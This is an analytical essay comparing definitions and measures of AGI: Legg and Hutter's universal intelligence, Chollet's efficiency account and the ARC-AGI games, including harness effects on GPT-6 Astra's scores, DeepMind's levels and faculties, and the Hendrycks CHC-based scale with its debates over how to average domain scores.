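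They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

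Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the computable environments μ, K(μ) is the complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward that π can expect in it.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because that program can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, ranks highest, though no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by its simplicity,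 and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The definition has advantages over the Turing test. It does not mention people, language or bodies, so French's intelligent alien could score very well. It is graded, so a slightly better learner gets a slightly higher score, even when a pass mark would fail both. It is exact, because anyone who accepts the formula and its settings must accept the same ranking of agents, even if nobody can calculate that ranking.

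Legg and Hutter also have a good answer to the Diogenes problem, based on a comparison between intelligence and randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Mathematicians therefore define randomness as the absence of any regularity, and accept that their tests only approximate it. Similarly, a builder can rig a machine for chess or an IQ test, but a method that worked in nearly every environment would be a general ability. Legg and Hutter are therefore not troubled by Block's list-reading machine. They would call a giant table of stored answers intelligent if it achieved a very high score, because they care only about how well it works.

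It is less clear that the formula captures what people want from AGI. The tasks in Gubrud's definition, such as running a mine or planning a battle, take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so a machine could fail at all of them and lose almost none of its score. Legg and Hutter would reply that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple and moderately complex environments, and so would be useful for many things. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about what accompanies a high score. They also admit that they do not know how well humans would score, and that some learning algorithms might beat us. This is awkward for a definition of AGI, since humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI, though Legg later proposed one for what he calls "minimal AGI".

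### Who chooses the weights

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer that runs the programs. For example, suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 2 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine, the complexities are swapped.

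| | Complexities 2 and 5 | Complexities 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228 | 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 = 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5/4 + 0.9/32 = 0.153 | 0.5/32 + 0.9/4 = 0.241 |

A leads on the first machine and B on the second, though neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. A program for one machine will run on another if one adds a translator, so switching machines changes any complexity by at most the translator's length. Mathematicians usually consider this harmless, since a few hundred more bits hardly matter for a file of a million. But in the formula every extra bit halves a weight, so a difference of three bits changes it by a factor of eight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as one keeps to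 simple machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the problem makes the score "entirely subjective". In their main construction, they take any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it dominates the sum. With a suitable choice of machine, doing nothing scores as close as one likes to the maximum. They also show that AIXI, as built for one machine, scores almost 0 on some other machine where other agents score almost 1.

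Leike and Hutter give an intuitive reason why the choice matters more for agents than for prediction. A program that only predicts sees the right answer each time, so a bad starting assumption leads to a limited number of mistakes. An agent that expects disaster from every unfamiliar action may never try one, and so may never find out that it was wrong.

They describe their own machines as unnatural, and a defender of the formula can fairly say that nobody would choose them. However, nobody has found an agreed way to pick out the natural ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translator would not be enough either, because in the construction above, with a margin of error of one in a thousand, the bad machine can run the good machine's programs with only about ten extra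 bits.

Leike and Hutter prove that when all computable environments count, no agent is better than another under every choice of weights. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. So if A beats B in one environment, B beats A in another, and some choice of weights puts B ahead. Although the formula is exact, it still depends on a judgement about which tasks matter, and that judgement is harder to see because it is made through the choice of reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

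The formula is also impossible to compute. To find the shortest program that does something, one would have to run all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether those still running will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to get around this, but acknowledged that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a simpler related test, the C-Test, which replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time. It consists of puzzles such as continuing the letters a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter's main complaint was that the test-taker only has to predict and never act. Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later proposed the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which AGI Society describes as generating interactive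 environments and allowing for agents of very different speeds. Any such test can only sample from the environments in the definition, so its makers still have to decide how to choose the sample.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar (2026) concludes more generally, in *The Relativity of AGI*, that the statement "this system is an AGI" is undefined until one specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, a way of scoring them and a limit on resources. He defines AGI by nine axioms, which cover breadth, adaptation, transfer of learning between tasks, the ability to combine skills, robustness, autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and obedience to constraints. The breadth axiom, for example, requires the system to reach a certain score on all but a small share of tasks drawn from the chosen mix.

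His first theorem states that one agent can be an AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes an agent that does better on one task than on a second, and compares a mix containing only the first task with a mix containing only the second. The proof is correct for breadth, but the result is weak because nobody would call an agent general for succeeding at a single task. The proof also doesn't establish the axioms on transfer and tool use, which compare the agent with a version of itself that lacks the experience or the tools.

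The next theorem concerns changes in the mix of tasks, and small changes can only cost an agent its status as an AGI if it was already close to the failure limit. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can do this to an agent, but his proof requires a task that the agent fails and a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose that the definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks. If the mix changes so that a task the agent always fails makes up 6 per cent of it, the agent no longer qualifies. But an agent that fails only 1 per cent of the original mix would still qualify after any change of up to 4 percentage points.

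Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average score across all possible mixes of a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst single task. He infers that no AGI standard can hold regardless of the mix. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that a system could meet such a standard only by being good enough at every task in the set, which is demanding but possible for some sets. Finally, he uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI by reading its code. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever. With a finite number of tasks and a strict time limit for each, an assessor could run the agent on all of them.

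Majumdar gives good reasons to specify the tasks before arguing about whether a system is general, but he does not show that claims of AGI are hopeless once the tasks are specified. He also points out that all learning methods do equally well when averaged equally over every possible pattern in the data, so a method can only be good at learning some kinds of thing at the expense of others. Legg and Hutter favour whatever a short program can generate, while Chollet favours the kinds of task that humans can learn.

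### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that AI research had been measuring skill and calling it intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a task. Intelligence, in his account, is how efficiently the system turns what it already has into new skill. Three quantities determine this:

- Priors are whatever relevant knowledge the system has before it starts on the task, whether evolution or a programmer put it there.
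- Experience is the information it receives while learning the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised on.

Leaving out some details, a system's intelligence is its average, over some range of tasks, of

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.5. If the first needed 2 units of priors and experience and the second needed 20, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.02. A conventional benchmark would give them the same score.

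Chollet thought that unlimited training data can produce skill without intelligence. With enough examples, a developer can cover nearly every situation in a test, and the system only has to find the stored example closest to the current one. Its skill is high, but the generalisation difficulty is close to zero and its experience is enormous. A programmer can get the same result through priors by writing in all the answers by hand.

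Chollet therefore disagrees with Legg and Hutter about Block's machine. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could do well on the universal measure by memorising the first moves AIXI would make, if rewards in the far future count for little. Legg and Hutter are willing to call such a machine intelligent, whereas Chollet would treat its stored table as a huge prior and say it has hardly any intelligence.

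Legg and Hutter had already argued against putting efficiency into the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make us call it more intelligent than a human. The example is convincing, but it concerns brain size, and under Chollet's formula only knowledge and practice count against an agent. The two definitions differ less over practice than they seem to, because, as Legg and Hutter point out, an agent that learns quickly collects more reward.

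A better objection to Chollet comes from people who care about the work a machine can do. An employer who needs contracts read has little reason to mind whether the system learned from ten contracts or ten million. In Gubrud's sense of AGI, skill gained from huge amounts of training data is as good as any other, if there is enough of it. Chollet would answer that such skill only covers situations somebody prepared for, and that work keeps producing new ones. How often new situations arise is an empirical question, and the answer varies greatly between jobs.

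Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because it also measures information by the length of the shortest program. For a large language model, even a rough estimate would require knowing what was in the training text. He therefore proposed a test meant to hold the hard-to-measure quantities constant, so that differences in skill would reflect differences in intelligence.

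### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input, producing the whole output grid with every cell correct. In one puzzle, the inputs contain closed green loops, and the outputs are the same except that the inside of each loop is yellow.

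Chollet designed the puzzles to need only "core knowledge", which psychologists think humans have from infancy or acquire very early. It includes simple counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. Because people and machines both start with roughly this knowledge and see the same few examples, Chollet hoped scores would reflect how well they learn.

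According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, when the team MindsAI reached 55.5 per cent in a competition that limited computing power. In 2025 the organisers replaced ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grids but combines several rules in each puzzle. The best team in that year's competition, NVARC, scored 24.03 per cent. Commercial models without those limits on computing have since done much better on both versions.

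Some of the systems that did well on ARC-AGI-1 are about as far from general intelligence as Deep Blue. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that first place in a 2025 award for papers on the puzzles went to TRM, a network with 7 million adjustable numbers that solved about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the model in the San Diego Turing tests, has more than 50,000 times as many. TRM cannot hold a conversation or read a contract, so it is a clear case of the Diogenes problem for a definition that requires a good score, though not for one that requires a perfect score. TRM solved only about 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that combining rules requires something it lacked.

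ARC-AGI-3 changed the format to a series of small turn-based games, played without instructions. The test-taker has to find out what its controls do, which object on the screen it controls and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, which build on one another. A preview appeared in July 2025 and the full version in March 2026. More than 1,200 people played the preview, mostly with success, while the best AI system, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 per cent. It was also a specialised program, which learned by trial and error.

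*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases a system's score on how many actions it takes. For each level, the scorers divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result. They cap the score at 115 per cent for each level and 100 per cent for the whole test. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 100 per cent for the level, one that takes 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 gets 1 per cent. A system that finished every level by exhaustive trial and error could therefore still score close to zero.

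This is a clever way to put part of Chollet's definition into practice, since actions in a new game are a direct measure of experience. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can do unlimited internal computing between actions without losing points. That is consistent with Chollet's formula, which doesn't penalize computing. But the score also leaves out everything the system learned before the game began, which the formula does count against it. The designers rely on the novelty of the games to make earlier learning useless. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model would need fewer actions in a new one, and part of its score would come from that training rather than from how efficiently it learns.

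### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

The best-documented results come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses on a private set of games and varied how much the model reasoned before each action.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
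| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it shortens the record when it gets too long, a process called compaction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

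Something similar had happened in July with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found this puzzling because, it says, the model had settled an old conjecture in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling retained reasoning and compaction tripled the score. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. The low score was therefore partly due to the model repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning.

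Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW also made this comparison but later corrected it. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare models with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

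Live Science also relays a report that OpenAI's draft announcement put Astra's score at 98.6 per cent, while the published version put it at 99.9. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed this and other shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, for maximum and high effort. It looks as though OpenAI switched to the better of two genuine runs. The effect is small for this benchmark because every run in the adapter scored above 96 per cent.

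The result on efficiency is more important for Chollet's definition. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as its baseline. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected machines to keep needing much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Instead it found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human.

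A sceptic can still doubt how much this shows about learning, because outsiders don't know how many similar games were in Astra's training, and Chollet's formula would count all of them. The people in the study also had a lifetime of experience, which in many cases included video games, but probably not games built to resemble these. Still, Astra had to discover the rules of each new game from very few actions. Its notes show that it recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact code it made up as it played. TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 was consistent with a narrow skill at grid puzzles. Astra's result is better evidence of an ability to learn, at least within small games with fixed rules.

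After Astra's launch, the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, claimed an even higher score of 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in their harness. Its listed score is 30.16 per cent. The self-reported figure is comparable with the listed score only if both come from the same games, since anyone can practise on the public ones. If it is correct, Astra's lead over other models in the standard harness is weak evidence of which of them could solve the games with suitable software around them.

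The November paper *Transforming Integer Grids* states in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs success on ARC-AGI-3. Models typically receive the screen as a grid of numbers, while people see a picture. If the paper is right, some low scores may reflect trouble seeing the objects more than trouble learning the rules. The paper also reports results for commercial models with unlimited computing separately from those in the official competition, where a system gets a single graphics chip, nine hours and no internet connection. Scores from the two settings are not interchangeable, so Majumdar's insistence on stating the budget is useful here.

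### Did the target move?

OpenAI's president had said at the launch that Astra might be the model people look back on as the first AGI. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but declined to make that claim. It defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September. It explained that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and do not represent how complex and open-ended the real world is.

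One could object that no machine will ever be allowed to pass, because the organisers keep replacing the test. Machines began to solve ARC-AGI-1, so the organisers made ARC-AGI-2, then ARC-AGI-3, and are now planning another version.

The history mostly supports the organisers, who each time named a missing ability and tested for it. ARC-AGI-2 tested whether systems could combine rules, and TRM's fall from 45 to 8 per cent shows that the gap was real for at least one of them. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced that the new version would test exploration, planning, memory and working out goals, none of which a static grid requires. The organisers never promised that a perfect score on any version would count as AGI. Their definition of AGI is about acquiring skills in general, which no set of grid games could fully test.

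But the organisers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score on a new version is partly a result of how they chose the tasks. It shows that some gap remains, but not how large the gap is compared with everything machines can already do. A search for human weaknesses would also find plenty. Chollet says AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is reasonable, but it depends on how hard people look, and a clever designer might always find another such task.

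The charge would have more force against the next version than against the last three. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Most people cannot build AI systems, and few produce important innovations. If a machine could learn everything an ordinary person can, and ARC Prize declined to call it AGI because it could not do these things, the standard would have risen from human learning to something closer to superintelligence. ARC Prize has not said it would do this, and it could instead use such tests to measure progress beyond AGI.

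## Definitions by the range of human mental abilities

ARC-AGI mainly tests how efficiently a system learns something new. Another approach lists the abilities that make up a human mind and defines AGI as a machine that matches people on all or most of them. Psychologists have tested such abilities in people for more than a century, so many tests already exist. Google DeepMind published a definition of this kind in 2023 and a more detailed one in 2026. In between, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, devised a scale on which AGI is 100 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent.

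### DeepMind's levels

To build the grid that separates breadth from level, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine earlier accounts of AGI and drew six principles from them:

- Judge a system by what it can do, whatever goes on inside it. AGI therefore doesn't require consciousness or human-like thought.
- Consider both how general the system is and how well it performs.
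- Require cognitive tasks, and "metacognitive" ones such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
- Ask what the system could do, even if nobody has deployed it, since the law or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
- Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

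Above the lowest two levels of performance, the grid compares a system with adults who have the skill in question.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
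| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system receives the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall, because they thought the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They thought the Competent level probably best matched many earlier definitions of AGI, and that OpenAI's definition, which concerns paid work, was closer to Virtuoso.

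The Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds. Most adults can't program, speak Portuguese or do calculus, so they count as unskilled at those tasks. An ordinary person is Competent at some things and Emerging at many others, which is roughly how Morris and colleagues described ChatGPT. An ordinary person does better if the list includes only tasks that people can typically do, as Morris and colleagues suggest in one passage, because nearly everyone then counts as skilled. But they don't settle the list, and they say only that a system must pass a very high share of it, probably below 100 per cent.

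Raters can easily lose track of the comparison group. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and outperforming nine out of ten of those people is much harder. They do call their placements approximate.

Another weakness is that the grid has six grades of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. A system that handles twenty kinds of office work and nothing else fits neither column well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) raise this objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They propose five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

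Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0, a human works without AI. At the next five levels, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which one to use. A car that can drive itself might still have its automation switched off for a driving test. If autonomy were part of the definition, a company could stop a system from being AGI by adding a button that a human must press before each action. The separate scale also helps people assess risk, because the same model poses different risks in different roles. As a consultant, it may lead people to trust it too much, while as an agent it may pursue goals that nobody intended.

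### Ten faculties and no total

In March 2026, a DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg published the list of abilities missing from the 2023 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

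Testers would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed. The result is a profile of ten percentages, which the researchers do not add together.

The 2023 grid compares a system's programming with that of programmers and its Portuguese with that of people who speak Portuguese. The new framework uses the same sample of people for every faculty, so the comparison for programming includes people who can't program. This is useful because a percentile then means the same thing in every faculty, and nobody has to decide who counts as skilled.

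Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median in all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the people in the lower half differ from one faculty to another. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median would outperform only about one person in 1,000 on all ten, since 0.5^10 is 1/1,024. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, though still less than half. For the same reason, most people in the sample would not be above the median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues don't propose this profile as a pass mark for AGI, which would require more than a typical human can do.

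The framework has not yet produced a profile of a real model, and the paper's examples are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many existing tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on the website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

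### CHC theory and the well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper scores AI systems against this definition using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human mental abilities, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of the paper's authors.

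CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Suppose a thousand people take two verbal tests, one of vocabulary and one of historical knowledge, and two spatial puzzles. Scores on the two verbal tests have a correlation of 0.7, as do scores on the two puzzles, but each verbal test has a correlation of only 0.3 with each puzzle. Two underlying factors, one verbal and one spatial, can account for most of this pattern. The correlations of 0.3 suggest that the two factors are correlated, and a more general factor above them can account for that.

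In 1993 Carroll published an analysis along these lines of more than 400 sets of test data. The resulting theory has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them and a general factor at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, at least loosely.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains derived from the broad abilities and gave each 10 points, divided among narrower skills. Some of the tasks come from psychological tests, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker is told only whether each choice was right and must work out the sorting rule from that. Others come from schools or from AI research. A system earns a point for physics if it gets the top mark in two Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. It earns a point for reading single sentences if it can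 reliably solve Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Levesque proposed as an alternative to the Turing test.

The scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, are as follows.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
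| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 means mastery of everything they test, which goes well beyond having a degree. Their results table includes no human scores, so a reader can't tell whether a typical graduate would score 95 or 75. This makes 57 per cent hard to interpret, because an actual human might not score 100.

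The total is also less exact than a benchmark score. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to assess by hand, and they usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for the points. They accept that different graders may reach different totals. But a developer can't get the points just by training a model on one dataset, because a grader can rephrase the questions or use new ones. That protection is worth some loss of exactness in a definition that companies may treat as a target.

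No one seems to have published scores on this scale for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website for the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The researchers had called a score of 100 unlikely within a year, and no one can check that forecast directly without newer scores.

### The zero for long-term memory

GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The system has to do ordinary tasks, such as recalling the name of someone it met yesterday, summarising the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday, repeating an address from earlier in the day, or formatting a balance sheet by a standard it learned that week.

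Language models are bad at retaining new information because developers adjust a model's numbers during training and then normally leave them fixed. During a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the stretch of text that it processes at one time. The conversation doesn't change the model, so the next conversation starts from the same point unless other software saves the text and supplies it again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

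Despite the zero, GPT-5 scores 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, nearly all of which it picked up during training. The theory treats retrieving stored knowledge as a separate domain, where GPT-5 scores 4. It earned those points for producing ideas and words quickly, and got none for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One of the test questions is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign.

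### How much should a zero cost?

Adding up equally weighted domain scores amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean penalizes weaknesses more. For ten domains, it is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so it is zero if any score is zero.

GPT-5's scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The arithmetic mean is 57 and the geometric mean is 0. Nearly all of the difference comes from the zero, since the other nine domains have an arithmetic mean of 63 and a geometric mean of 58. The next table shows the effect of changing only the score for long-term memory storage.

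| Storage score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 0 |
| 1% | 57 | 39 |
| 10% | 58 | 49 |
| 30% | 60 | 54 |

An improvement from 0 to 1 per cent, which might be one lucky answer, raises the geometric mean by 39 points. Improving from 1 to 30 per cent raises it by only another 15. It seems wrong for a measure of general intelligence to depend so much on such a small difference, but it also seems wrong for a complete inability to remember yesterday to lose only a tenth of the marks.

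Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between the two. He uses a family of averages that includes both. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a number p, the average is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati calculates M(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

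These figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. The formula can't use a zero when p is negative, so he replaces each one with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, when the true value is 0. If the replacement were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be 8 per cent. He also starts from a total of 58 per cent, one point more than the published score, but this makes little difference.

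The range of p also matters, because nearly the whole negative half contributes nothing to the score of a system with a zero in any domain. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would therefore get only about 38 per cent. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 with a storage score of 30 per cent and its other scores unchanged. His formula would give it roughly 55 per cent, more than double GPT-5's score, though the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points. The measure therefore depends mostly on whether any domain is close to zero, and much less on how balanced the others are.

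Fourati supports his figure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a set of puzzles depends on how hard the designers made them. The same model would have scored much higher on an easier set without becoming any more coherent.

His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. In people, a poor working memory limits reasoning, and in engineering, a system's weakest part may limit the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with much of this. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component, warn that their total score could be misleading, and recommend publishing the full profile. But their results show that the dependence can be weaker in machines. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics with no long-term storage, which is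 hard to imagine in a person who learned mathematics in the usual way.

The best average therefore depends on the work. If someone asks the machine unrelated questions, it matters little that it forgets each one, so the arithmetic mean describes its usefulness fairly well. But a machine that runs an office for a year needs to remember what happened months earlier, and skill at calculus can't make up for a poor memory. Since no average can describe both cases, the advice to look at the profile is right.

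Fourati also applies geometric means to the skills within each domain. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70 to 19 per cent if he keeps the weights, or to 5 if he doesn't, because the model failed the card-sorting task. He takes this as a sign that 24 per cent is too generous. It also shows that a strict average depends on how many separate skills a tester lists, since a longer list makes it more likely that a system, or a person, will have a zero somewhere.

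### Human tests on a machine

People's ability to repeat digits backwards is correlated with their reasoning ability, so psychologists can learn something about a person's reasoning from a few minutes of this test. As with IQ scores, the correlation may not hold in a machine. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether human tests were suitable for computers before using them this way.

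For example, GPT-4 got full marks for writing essays but none for recognising letters, a skill that includes counting the r's in "raspberry". People learn their letters before they write essays, so a person with those scores would be very unusual. GPT-4 receives text in fragments that often contain several letters, so it doesn't get the spelling of a word letter by letter, as a reader does. Its score on the letter tasks, which measure literacy in people, therefore partly reflected how its developers had split up the text.

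Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that this is a reason to test the narrow skills separately, since a tester who assumed that good writers know their letters would have missed the gap. This is a strong reply, because it means their method doesn't need human correlations to hold in machines. But it doesn't explain why these ten domains are the right ones. Researchers found them through factor analysis, which relies on differences between people and so can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, almost any adult reading in a kitchen will notice if the stove catches fire. A test of this would show almost no difference between people, so it wouldn't help to identify a factor, even though a machine might fail it.

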